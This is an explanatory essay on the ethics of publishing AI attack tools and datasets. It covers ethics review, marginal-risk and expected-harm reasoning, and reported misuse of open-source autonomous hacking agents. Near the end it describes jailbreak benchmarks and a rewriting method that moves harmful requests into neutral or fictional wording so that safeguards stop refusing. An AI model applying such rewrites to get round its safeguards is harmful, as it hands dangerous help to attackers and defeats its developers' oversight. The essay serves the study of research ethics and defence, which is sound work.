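# Publishing attack tools and datasets in AI security research, and how ethics review of human-subject studies affects defence

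## Attack datasets, ethics boards and the path of a security study

AI security research is the study of how people attack AI systems, how they use AI to attack other people, and what can stop these attacks. Much of the work involves building attacks. To test whether a chatbot's safeguards hold, researchers have to write prompts that might break them, and to test whether office workers can spot a fraudulent email, they have to write the email. This produces attack material, which is any tool, code, prompt collection, dataset or trained model that a person could use to carry out an attack.

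Researchers then have to decide how much of that material to publish, knowing that criminals as well as defenders can read it. If the study involved people, an ethics board will usually have reviewed it before it started. This board is a committee at the researchers' institution, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States.

An attack dataset is a collection of attack material, such as harmful requests to test on a chatbot, inputs that have already worked against one, malicious code, or fraudulent messages. It may also include records of how targets responded. These records contain no attacks, but they show which attacks succeed, which is useful to attackers. Security researchers call such material dual use, meaning it is useful for both protection and harm. Defence work is research that prevents, detects or limits attacks, including tests of existing protections. Writing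 a hundred fake emails to test a company's spam filter is therefore defence work, even though a thief could send the same emails.

### What defenders do with attack data

The most direct use of an attack dataset is testing defences. Phishing emails imitate legitimate messages so that the recipient will click a bad link, open a bad attachment or give something away. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites earlier work showing that email filters that rely on fixed rules, keywords and the sender's reputation do much worse once a language model has reworded a phishing email. A company needs reworded emails to test whether its own filter has this weakness. The paper describes a pipeline that takes real emails as templates and has a language model write variants. The pipeline produced 19,800 synthetic emails from 3,300 real ones, and the researchers released the collection openly.

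Detectors also need examples to learn from. In *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026), researchers used public collections of real emails to guide language models in writing new phishing emails, then combined both sets as training data. A detector trained only on the older style would be unlikely to recognise the newer one.

Sharing datasets also lets outsiders check other people's claims. If a team announces that its detector catches nearly everything, outsiders need the team's emails to see whether that is true and whether the emails were a good test. The *Ethics and open science policy* of the USENIX Security Symposium, one of the four leading conferences in the field, requires authors to share datasets, scripts and source code. The organisers will reject a paper if its authors fail to do so, even after accepting it.

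### A team that wants to catch AI-written phishing

Suppose a university team wants to build a detector for phishing emails written by AI. It writes a program that prompts a language model to produce such emails. A detector most needs to catch the emails that fool people, so the team shows them to volunteers and records what they do. The team would then like to publish the emails, the program and the response records.

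The team is imaginary, but a real group has done something similar. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (Winokur, Treiman and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of emails built around an invented company. The researchers are affiliated with Sandia National Laboratories, a contractor to the US Department of Energy rather than a university. They began with 40 emails from an earlier experiment and used ChatGPT to write new ones in pairs, one legitimate and one phishing, on the same workplace subject. Team members reviewed each pair and rewrote or replaced the weak ones. They kept 146 of 169 candidates.

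Thirty volunteers, recruited online and paid $12 each, took a short lesson on the signs of phishing and then sorted the emails. They got 82.1% right overall, but labelled 25.3% of the phishing emails as legitimate. They had just had the lesson and knew that some of the emails were fake, so the figure may be a poor guide to how people judge emails in their own inboxes.

Winokur and colleagues also trained simple detectors on the emails. The best one correctly sorted 96.5% of the emails held back from its training. That seems better than the humans did, but 146 emails is a small set, and the group concedes that text written with ChatGPT's help may contain patterns that real office email lacks, which a detector could be picking up on. The argument for releasing the data is that anyone who doubts the result can download and examine it.

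The release contains five files, including the final emails, the original 40, and each volunteer's answers with identifying details removed. It includes no program for producing more emails. The group had used ChatGPT on one pair at a time, with people correcting its output. The university team's program would run without human correction, which makes publishing it a bigger step than publishing a fixed set of messages.

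The results are also dual use. Volunteers recognised 88.3% of phishing emails about surveys and prizes but only 41.7% of those about physical access and security. A company could use that comparison to decide what its staff training should cover, and a fraudster could use it to choose a topic for phishing emails. The comparison is weak evidence, however, because the second figure is based on two emails.

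The university team's study goes through two reviews before it is published. An ethics board examines the plan before the team collects any data from volunteers, and asks mainly how the study will affect them. A conference's reviewers then examine the finished paper, and they increasingly ask how publishing it will affect everyone else.

### The board, before collection

The board reviews the study because the volunteers are human subjects, which roughly means living people about whom a researcher obtains data by interacting with them or by using their identifiable private information. According to Johnson, Bellovin and Keromytis in *Computer Security Research with Human Subjects*, board members consider whether subjects know enough about the risks and benefits, whether the researchers have reduced the risks as far as they can, and whether the expected benefits outweigh the remaining risks.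 For the email team, the practical questions include how to word the consent form, how to store the answers, and what to do if a volunteer is upset at having fallen for a fake message from the bank. At Sandia, the laboratory's Human Subjects Board approved the procedures and every participant gave consent.

The hardest issue to settle with the ethics board will be how honest to be with volunteers. Johnson and colleagues point out that people behave differently once they know a study is about how they respond to an attack. A team that wants to observe natural behaviour has to ask the board for permission to hide the study's purpose, and will often have to explain the real purpose to the volunteers afterwards.

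The board will probably not discuss the stranger who, two years later, receives one of the team's emails from a criminal who downloaded the dataset. US boards work under the Common Rule, the federal regulation for research on people that government agencies conduct or fund. The *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), published by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), gives the current wording, under which a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it is responsible for. The example in the text is an effect on public policy. Whether a criminal's reuse of a dataset counts as a long-range effect is open to argument, but a board that would rather not consider such reuse can cite this provision.

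In *Bridging the Distance*, Carpenter and Dittrich argue that ethics review has a gap, because boards concentrate on people the researcher deals with directly, while much of the danger in computer security research falls on people across a network whom the researcher never meets. Carpenter and Dittrich want boards to ask less about consent and more about who could get hurt.

The ethics board does affect publication in one way. When researchers collect identifiable information, the Common Rule requires the consent form to include a statement either that they might remove the identifiers and share the data for future studies, or that they will not. A team that chooses the second statement, perhaps because it reassures volunteers, gives up its right to publish the response records before collecting them.

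### The conference, before publication

Reviewers see a paper after its volunteers have taken part, but the release of its tools and data can still be discussed. USENIX, the association behind the symposium, has told authors for 2027 that reviewers will judge the ethics of both the research and its implications, and may reject papers on ethical grounds. The 2026 rule, which Li (2026) reproduces for students in *Ethics in Security and Privacy 2*, already required authors to consider everyone the work might affect, including society at large, and how publication might affect them "now and in the future". *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) is meant to help people write this analysis. One possible harm it lists is that disclosed tools and methods may enable malicious actors.

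The email team would therefore have to name the volunteers, the people who might one day receive its emails, the companies that run mail filters, and any real firm whose style the program can copy. A reviewer might well accept publishing the emails but ask why the program has to be public. The same conference wants source code to be shared, so the team can't simply leave the program unmentioned.

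Conferences took on this role partly because of a case in which asking an ethics board did not help. Researchers testing whether they could slip security flaws into open source software experimented on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without its developers' consent. According to *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), peer reviewers advised the researchers to contact their board, which decided that the work was not human-subjects research. A leading conference accepted the paper, but the researchers withdrew it after a public row. Top conferences then set up their own ethics committees to examine submissions that reviewers flag.

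### Where the rules came from

The board's focus on participants grew out of abuses in medical research. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg trials produced a code for judging doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. In the United States, the Tuskegee study followed the untreated course of syphilis in poor Black men from the rural South and kept effective treatment from them long after it became generally available. In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which created a commission to identify principles for ethical research on people. The commission set them out in the Belmont Report of April 1979, which HHS keeps online as *Read the Belmont Report*.

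The Belmont Report sets out three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who can't. Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing benefits and minimizing possible harms. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commission also wrote that research may affect subjects' families and society at large, but that risks and benefits to the immediate subject normally carry special weight.

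According to HHS, the department and the Food and Drug Administration revised their own rules in 1981, basing them on the Belmont Report, and in 1991 fifteen federal departments and agencies adopted a shared text, which is why it is called the "Common Rule". The revised version dates from January 2017 and took effect in July 2018.

None of these authors had computer networks much in mind. *The Menlo Report* (2012) attempts to apply Belmont to research on information and communication technology. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for it, and a working group met over sixteen months to produce it. The lead authors, Dittrich and Kenneally, published a draft in December 2011 and an amended text the following August. Their main change was to have reviewers begin by asking whether a study could harm humans, not only whether it has human subjects. They kept Belmont's three principles and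 added a fourth, respect for law and public interest. All four apply to the email team.

Respect for persons covers the volunteers' consent and extends to people who are affected by the research without being its target. If a volunteer forwards a fake payroll notice to a colleague, the colleague becomes part of the experiment without having agreed to it. Consent to one research use doesn't count as consent to another, so the team should raise the release of the response records at the start.

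Under the principle of beneficence, *The Menlo Report* lists malicious actors as stakeholders because they use published research, and it expects researchers to judge whether that misuse might outweigh the good the work does. The team would have to judge the emails, the program and the records separately, and could easily reach a different answer for each.

Under the principle of justice, researchers may not pick volunteers because they are convenient or easy to fool. The team could recruit retired people if it had a reason to study fraud against them, but not because they clicked more. Dittrich and Kenneally also treat the timing of disclosure as a matter of fairness. When researchers publish a flaw, attackers may exploit it faster than anyone can fix it, and users bear the harm in the meantime. Releasing a phishing program before filter makers can adapt to it would raise the same problem.

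The fourth principle calls for researchers to check which laws and contracts apply to their work. Laws on phishing, bulk email and privacy may all apply, as may private contracts, which for this team would include the terms of the company whose language model writes the emails. The principle also calls for researchers to be open about their methods and results, and to make data available for legitimate research under controls based on their assessment of the harms. This gives the team reasons both to publish and to withhold some material, and the team must decide how much to release.

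The Menlo Report was written as guidance and recommended no particular means of enforcement. Sri Ramulu and colleagues report that the Department of Homeland Security has since marked it as archived, without providing a replacement or a more current reference. Security conferences still refer authors to it.

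## How much a published dataset or tool adds to what attackers can do

The email team could release the phishing emails, the program that writes them, or the records of how volunteers responded. Before choosing, it needs to estimate the added capability of each release, meaning what attackers could do afterwards that they could not do, or not as easily, before. A fraudster with a chatbot can already produce a fake payroll notice in about a minute, so publishing another one adds almost nothing, however convincing it is.

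The idea is close to what Kapoor and colleagues call marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They wanted people to compare the danger of an AI model that anyone can download with the danger of existing tools. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) lists the steps of their method: identify the threat, work out the risk and defences that exist without the model, look for evidence that the model adds to the risk, ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

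In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark they built for MLCommons, an industry consortium. It measures how well AI models resist jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. When deciding what to publish, they asked whether a piece of information only documents a weakness or makes it materially easier to exploit, by saving an attacker effort, expertise or resources.

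### Alarming material and useful material

How much a dataset helps attackers does not depend on how shocking it looks. A request for help making a nerve agent is shocking, but it does not explain how to make one. Lists of such requests may also contain less than they appear to. *The AI Safety Illusion* argues that they use alarming cue words so heavily that the requests become unrealistic, and reports that over 70% of the entries in AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, exceed a similarity score of 0.9. By contrast, a spreadsheet of volunteers' answers looks harmless but can help a fraudster.

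Maple and colleagues had to separate how alarming a subject is from how much publication would help attackers when they decided which results to publish. Child-safety experts advised the group that publishing each AI system's results on the sexual exploitation of children would help the organisations that respond to such abuse, and the group expects to do so once it can attach margins of error. It plans to keep results on mass-casualty weapons pooled across systems, because lack of specialised knowledge is a large part of what stops attackers there.

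### What each kind of material saves an attacker

Lists of harmful requests without answers save an attacker the least work. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) released 179 requests about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons in *ClearHarm*. They wanted requests that serve only offensive purposes, because many entries in older lists resemble legitimate questions and need only a small rewording to become ones that a model may properly answer. They wrote the list by asking an AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to propose categories and then examples. Anyone else could do the same in an afternoon, so the open release probably added close to nothing.

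Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, built a bigger list from 17,175 existing prompts in four public benchmarks. They filtered these down to 3,133 and had five AI models sort them into requests for runnable code and requests for explanations. All five models gave the same label to 69.3% of the prompts. The bank contains 1,554 requests for malicious code but no malicious code itself. An attacker who obtained it would save the work of collecting and sorting prompts, and could perhaps run the whole list against several models to find one that complies. Young and Moody gated access to the bank even though its prompts came from public benchmarks, so it is harder to obtain than a list of questions about nuclear weapons.

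*JBRL robustness eval* uses the same 179 ClearHarm questions but includes responses from successful jailbreaks. If those responses are accurate, a reader can get answers to the questions without getting past a model's safeguards. The publishers restrict access to authorised defensive-security research.

Records of human responses save an attacker some trial and error, but a fraudster with a large mailing list can easily learn the same thing by sending two versions of an email and counting clicks. The records are more useful to an attacker who plans a few expensive attempts on carefully chosen victims and can't do a practice run. They also stay useful for a long time because people's habits change slowly.

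An attacker who has working attack inputs doesn't need to search for them. How much this helps depends heavily on the target. Maple and colleagues applied known jailbreaks to eight downloadable AI systems and found that the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The share rose by an average of about 21 percentage points for the three smaller systems but fell for three of the larger ones. An average may understate the benefit to a real attacker, who can try several jailbreaks and keep the one that works. The group published the broad categories of attack but withheld the exact prompts, templates and code.

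Small differences in how a release is packaged also affect how much it helps attackers. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) accompanies the release of two sets of test attacks on AI applications, one with 17 attacks and the other with 60. The researchers reasoned that the techniques were already public and that the attacks, which target four mock applications, would need adapting to work on a real one. They did not release the engine that runs the attacks.

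Malicious code can save an attacker more work than a jailbreak does, because it is already written. Young and Moody call executable code a ready-to-run weapon, in contrast to security knowledge, which a person must still apply. But a given sample has a fixed purpose, and if it relies on a particular software flaw, it won't work on patched machines. Attackers may also be able to get similar code from a language model. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025 researchers had shown that language models could write working Windows malware that often evaded detection, although the models still did poorly on at least one benchmark of the same skill.

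Of the tools and datasets that researchers publish, autonomous attack agents add the most to what attackers can do. An agent combines a language model with software that lets it run hacking tools, read the results and choose its next step. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) give several reasons to treat agents differently from older tools. The user needs much less skill. An agent can move on to new targets, so there is no single flaw whose owner the researchers could warn before publishing. Anyone can also later replace the agent's model with a stronger one, without the original developers' help or consent. The success rate of one research prototype, cochise, rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with a newer generation of models. Researchers often justify releasing such agents by saying that they are too weak to do real damage, but a gain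 of that size makes this a poor long-term assurance.

This suggests that the email team should be more careful with the program than with anything else on its list. The program isn't a hacking agent, but its owner can use it against a new company and give it a better model next year, while the finished emails will stay the same.

### Shevlane and Dafoe on who gains from disclosure

Defenders read publications too, so what a publication adds to attackers' capability is only part of its effect. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out what decides which side gains more. They were responding to an argument about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI partly withheld in February 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security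 term for telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, now more often called coordinated disclosure. Critics also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would easily build their own model and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that lessons about software flaws applied to AI.

Their account of the attackers' side starts with whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another. It then covers whether attackers could use what they read. Some publications contain everything a person needs, while others are useless without money, equipment or years of training. Together, these considerations imply that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not capable enough to have found it alone.

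Who gains most from a release depends on what is released. A scientific insight mainly helps skilled people who had nearly found it themselves. Published code helps less skilled people, since an expert could rebuild it from the paper. A trained model's weights, the numbers that make it work, help those who can't afford to train it. In the email team's case, an organised fraud gang probably gains little from the program, and someone who can barely use a computer may not get it running, so the main concern is people between these two extremes.

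Warning defenders about a threat they already know also achieves little. For disclosure to protect anyone, somebody has to work on a solution, an effective solution has to exist, and it has to reach the people at risk without too much expense or disruption. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw entirely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Outsiders also find software flaws all the time, so keeping one secret gives little protection. Publishing a flaw after the maker has had time to prepare a patch therefore often improves security.

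Human weaknesses are harder to fix than software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that they cannot change quickly. A company could require a second check on every payment, but it would have to persuade all its staff to accept the inconvenience. Automatic detection may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and screening phone calls would mean surveillance and false alarms.

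AI models fall somewhere between software and people in how easily their weaknesses can be fixed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a known jailbreak for every user at once, but this may stop only one wording of the attack and leave the underlying weakness. There is no central way to patch models that people have already downloaded, which Maple and colleagues count among the reasons for caution. Shevlane and Dafoe would ask whether the weakness is fundamental to the system or whether a superficial change could remove it, and for many jailbreaks this is still unclear.

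Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reason from examples, don't measure outcomes, and leave out the wider benefits of open science. Their conclusion is best read as a reason to examine each release, because some misuse of AI does have an easy and effective fix.

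The most contentious part of the framework concerns what other researchers publish. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) defends releasing an AI agent for analysing security incidents partly by arguing that comparable benchmarks and attack agents are already public, so few people would gain by adapting this one. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude that argument, as well as the claim that another group will soon publish the same thing. They think a researcher should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

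This conflicts with a strict measure of added capability, which counts only what one release changes. The strict measure seems right for exact copies, because withholding Young and Moody's prompts protects nobody while all four source benchmarks stay online. It is less convincing for tools that are only similar, because each new one may be easier to use or suit a different target, and every author can cite the other tools to argue that their own adds little.

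### A simple model of expected harm

A small calculation makes these trade-offs easier to see:

expected harm = number of potential attackers × share who attack × success rate × loss per success

All figures in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people could carry out a fraud, 1% of them try it once in a year, 20% of those succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. That makes 100 attackers, 20 successes and an expected harm of $1,000,000. Now suppose a research group publishes a tool and the share who attack rises to 1.5%. The group hopes defenders will also learn from the tool and lower the success rate.

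| Invented case | Attackers | Success rate | Successes | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 100 | 20% | 20 | $1,000,000 |
| Release, defences unchanged | 150 | 20% | 30 | $1,500,000 |
| Release, success rate falls to 14% | 150 | 14% | 21 | $1,050,000 |
| Release, success rate falls to 13% | 150 | 13% | 19.5 | $975,000 |

The release reduces harm only if the success rate falls below 13.3%, a third lower than before. If the release had doubled the number of attackers, the rate would have had to fall by more than half. A release that improves defences only modestly can therefore leave people worse off, even though attacks fail more often.

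The success rate can fall without any improvement in defences. Suppose the original 100 attackers still succeed 20% of the time, while the 50 newcomers are less skilled and succeed only 2% of the time. Together they have 21 successes in 150 attempts, which is the 14% case in the table, and expected harm is up by $50,000. To tell whether publication helped, a researcher would need to compare attackers of similar skill before and after.

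The model also gives some support to Shevlane and Dafoe's rule about the whole field. Suppose ten groups each publish a similar tool, and each tool raises the share who attack by 0.05 percentage points. If defences don't change, each group adds $50,000 of expected harm and can say its own contribution is small, but together they add $500,000.

One objection is that averages treat very different dangers as equal. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion disaster has the same expected harm as the invented fraud, yet most people would want more caution about the disaster. Maple and colleagues judged their own materials by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one, and treated every publication as irreversible. That approach makes sense for weapons that could kill thousands, but it would probably block much useful work on phishing emails, because somebody can always imagine a terrible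 outcome.

### Which terms researchers can measure, and what better AI does to them

Some researchers use fuller versions of this model. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) combine attackers and attempts into a single volume of attacks, and add a multiplier for how freely people can use an AI model. The multiplier is 1 for public access through a company's service, lower for gated access, and potentially higher for a model that anyone can download and alter. The researchers make clear that these multipliers are their own guesses.

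The success rate is the easiest term to measure, at least in a laboratory. The Sandia volunteers mislabelled about a quarter of the phishing emails, and a jailbreak benchmark gives the rate as a percentage. Tests of hacking ability show that the rate can also change quickly. Anterola and colleagues collect results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 1.7 steps on average, though with a tenth of the computing budget that later models had. Two models released in April 2026 completed the whole attack, GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

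With only ten attempts, a result of 2 in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Anterola and colleagues also caution that success on the test range doesn't directly estimate success in real crime. Better models also help defenders lower the rate. Happe and colleagues note that Mozilla identified 423 security fixes for its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025.

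Loss per success is partly measurable, because victims file complaints and insurance claims. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses from 859,532 complaints in 2024, or about $19,000 per complaint. But many victims never report, and Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for worldwide damage, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better AI could raise the loss per success by letting attackers take on larger and better-defended victims.

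Much less is known about how many people could attack and how many of them will. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) observes that researchers have widely studied the cost of incidents, but estimates of their likelihood remain largely qualitative. Even in finance, which criminals have long targeted heavily, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete data on AI-enabled attacks against large firms. When Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts to estimate quantities and probabilities for one ransomware scenario, the experts disagreed far more about the quantities, such as the number of attackers. Some of that difference may arise because counts, unlike probabilities, have no fixed upper limit.

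The share who attack is also the term that a release is most likely to change. A rise from 1% to 1.5% was enough to decide the invented example, and no one could detect a real shift of that size with present data. Better AI makes the number of potential attackers even harder to estimate, because more people become able to attack as the necessary skill falls. When one person can run many agents at the same time, the number of people is also a poor guide to the number of attacks.

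Murray and colleagues tried to estimate how AI affects all the terms together, across nine kinds of cyberattack. With the AI available in late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine, most for phishing. No single term accounted for the results. The estimates deserve little weight because most came from a language model simulating various security experts, with one human expert checking for implausible values. Human experts also assessed a ransomware scenario and predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts did.

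The finding on phishing fits the earlier review by Guo and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that criminals were already using AI against people on a large scale, while most AI attacks on software were still research demonstrations. Phishers already have AI, so a file of finished emails from the email team probably adds little to what they can do. But phishing targets people, who can't be patched like software, so the team can't count on defenders to offset whatever the program does add.

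## The arguments for and against publishing attack tools and datasets

Security researchers were arguing about publishing attacks long before AI could write one. Happe and colleagues describe two camps. Many practitioners favoured full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw or a tool openly so that defenders have to act. Software makers and the response teams that coordinate warnings preferred coordinated disclosure, with a private warning first. The email team would meet both camps if it asked for advice about its program, and the people who told it to publish would probably rely on some mix of four premises:

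1. Attackers already have the same thing, or will soon find it.
2. Defenders need real attack data to build and test protections.
3. Open material lets other people check researchers' claims.
4. Publicity makes vendors fix their flaws.

Under premise 1, publishing does little harm, and under premises 2 to 4, it does some good. Someone who doubts premise 1 can still favour a release, but only if the good is large.

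Elastic's *Why we release our security research* presents much of this case. Researchers at Endgame, a security firm that later became part of Elastic, wrote it in 2019, a week after OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-2. Endgame had published a "malware gym", which trains a program to alter malicious files until an AI-based virus detector no longer recognises them. It had also published EMBER, a dataset and detector that other researchers could study and attack. The researchers argued that exposing a detector's weaknesses helps defenders, that they had published the best known defence alongside the gym, and that attackers had much easier ways to avoid detection.

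Endgame also had a business reason to publish. It sold protection software, and a firm that finds weaknesses in AI-based detectors advertises its expertise. In a note at the top of the post, Elastic directs readers to its security products.

### Premise 1: attackers will have it anyway

Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues use this premise to justify releasing malicious code in *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026). PowerShell is a scripting language built into Windows, and attackers like it because it can control much of the machine. The researchers collected 817 complete malicious scripts and added 1,127 one-line commands from their own earlier work. They argue that all of the code was already public and that the dataset introduces no new malicious code.

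The argument that publishing the dataset changes little leaves out the work that went into it. The scripts came from many places, and about a quarter contained code scrambled to hide its purpose. The researchers unscrambled it, removed duplicates and wrote a plain-language description of each script. They call the result the first structured repository of its kind, which is hard to reconcile with that argument.

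Their own experiment gives a sense of what the extra work is worth. They trained small downloadable language models on the descriptions and scripts, had the models write malware from descriptions held back from training, and ran the output in an isolated copy of Windows. For each generated script they compared the set of security alerts it triggered, A, with the set that the real malware triggered, B:

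similarity = alerts in both A and B ÷ alerts in A or B

The best model had a median similarity of 84.5%, and 48.4% of its scripts set off exactly the same alerts as the originals. The isolated system lacked the full protections of a company network, so these figures are better evidence of how closely the models copy malware than of whether the malware would succeed. The dataset would still be a good start for an attacker who wanted a private malware-writing model without safeguards. Pianese and colleagues judge that the benefit to defenders outweighs this risk, but they do not measure either.

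The usual objection to premise 1 is that skilled attackers may already have the material, but a ready-made tool equips everyone else. Endgame's researchers accepted this objection in the case of GPT-2. They thought governments could rebuild the full model, but that "we should probably not let every script kiddie" have it. A script kiddie is someone who runs attack tools they couldn't write.

Research on ordinary software flaws supports both the premise that some attackers already know about flaws before they are made public and the objection that publicity helps many more attackers use them. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitraș searched records from 11 million computers for files that exploited flaws before anyone had announced them. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had typically been exploiting for about 312 days before the announcement. After the announcements, the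 volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. That figure is the extreme case, and the study tracked announcements of flaws, which may or may not have come with working attack code. But it does show how much attacks can increase once all attackers can look up a flaw that only a few knew about.

### Published agents in the hands of attackers

AI attack agents now offer a more direct test of premise 1. In late 2025, a server that attackers had left exposed turned out to hold a copy of HexStrike AI, an openly available attack framework. The cases from 2026 are much larger.

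The best documented example is ARTEX, described in the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands, run them and adapt. By August attackers were using it, and some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Attackers took personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service provided a route into more than 2,250 further customer accounts.

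The FBI adds that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once, which closely matches the objection about unskilled attackers. However, the FBI does not break down the attackers by skill, and another case suggests that skilled people benefit too.

That case involves Cairn, a similar open-source agent. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports findings by the security company Palo Alto Networks that Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026. They gained access or took data at 10 of them, often after typing little more than a web domain and a one-line goal. The attackers were skilled enough to build their own add-on for Cairn, and for one target they had collected network addresses and shared passwords beforehand. Palo Alto Networks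 believes, with moderate confidence, that they were gathering intelligence for China.

According to Zorz, the company's researchers thought that one person or a small team had done it all. The weaknesses were familiar, such as poor passwords and old published flaws, and the researchers thought the AI increased the number of attacks but not their sophistication. So a free tool probably let people who could already have broken into any one of these organisations attack 19 of them. A released tool saves skilled attackers the time it would take to build it and to use each break-in technique by hand. People arguing over premise 1 usually assume that these attackers gain nothing from a release because they could build the tool themselves.

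Other reports describe the same increase in scale. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) mentions that the security company CrowdStrike saw a group use ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers attacks with a third open-source agent. The security company Kaspersky found the same agent in a campaign against education organisations in Africa and Latin America, where the attackers used it to go from early exploration to full control of a network.

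Many of these findings come from companies that sell protection, and alarming reports are good for their business. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), whose title uses the US government's new term for AI, also describes ARTEX as one example of a broader move to automated attacks. But the FBI's notice on ARTEX cites outside research, so it isn't a fully independent check. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) notes that the FBI did not say which agencies the attackers had targeted.

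It is also unclear what the attackers would have done without these tools. Italian and Swiss agencies have warned about ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, Cairn, PentAGI and DeepSeek Harness, and an attacker who couldn't get one of them could have tried another. Premise 1 is therefore plausible for any single agent but much less plausible for all five together. Shevlane and Dafoe had this situation in mind when they asked researchers to choose a policy for the whole field.

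### Premise 2: defenders need real attack data

Few people dispute premise 2 in general, because testing a filter requires attacks to run through it. The disagreement is over whether the attacks in public datasets resemble real ones. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) argues that those in AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar list, do not.

*The AI Safety Illusion* criticises lists of harmful requests for using alarming cue words, such as "without getting caught", which real attackers would rarely use. The lists are also repetitive. More than 45% of AdvBench's requests have a near-copy elsewhere in the list. On a looser measure of similarity, only about 11% of its requests are unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems.

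Golchin and Wetter then tested whether the loaded wording made AI models refuse. They removed near-copies and gave the remaining requests to GPT-5.1 with eight examples of how to rewrite them. The model replaced alarming words with neutral ones and moved real people and institutions into invented settings, such as a game world, while keeping the harmful aim and the details. Golchin and Wetter gave the old and new versions to ten AI models. GPT-5.1 also judged the answers, and a rewritten request counted as a success only if the answer was both unsafe and practical in the real world. They repeated the test on StrongREJECT, a dataset they had not used to design the method.

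| Dataset | Requests tested | Success with original wording | Success after one rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

The percentages are averages over ten models. When the rewriting model was given its failed attempts and could try again, the success rate reached at least 90% against every model. A developer who had tested the ten models only with AdvBench's original wording would have concluded that they resist about 96% of harmful requests.

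These numbers may be unreliable for several reasons. The same model rewrote the requests and judged the answers, although the researchers compared its judgements with people's. Moving a request into a game world may change what the attacker is asking for. The description of how real attackers write comes from earlier literature and common sense, and the comparison dataset consists of maths problems instead of recorded attacks. Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company that would benefit if AI developers decided that free datasets weren't good enough. Even so, these problems can't easily explain a jump from 4% to 88%. At the very least, the original lists leave out a simple kind of attack that works.

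The finding applies to lists of blunt requests. It is weak evidence about datasets that start from real attacks, like the PowerShell scripts or the phishing collections that use real emails as templates. A supporter of publication could reply that the remedy for unrealistic data is to publish realistic data. That would surely be right for defenders, but attackers would want realistic data too. For example, *Intent Laundering* showed that AdvBench was unrealistic by using a new method that got past the safeguards of every model tested, and it printed the prompts that run the method.

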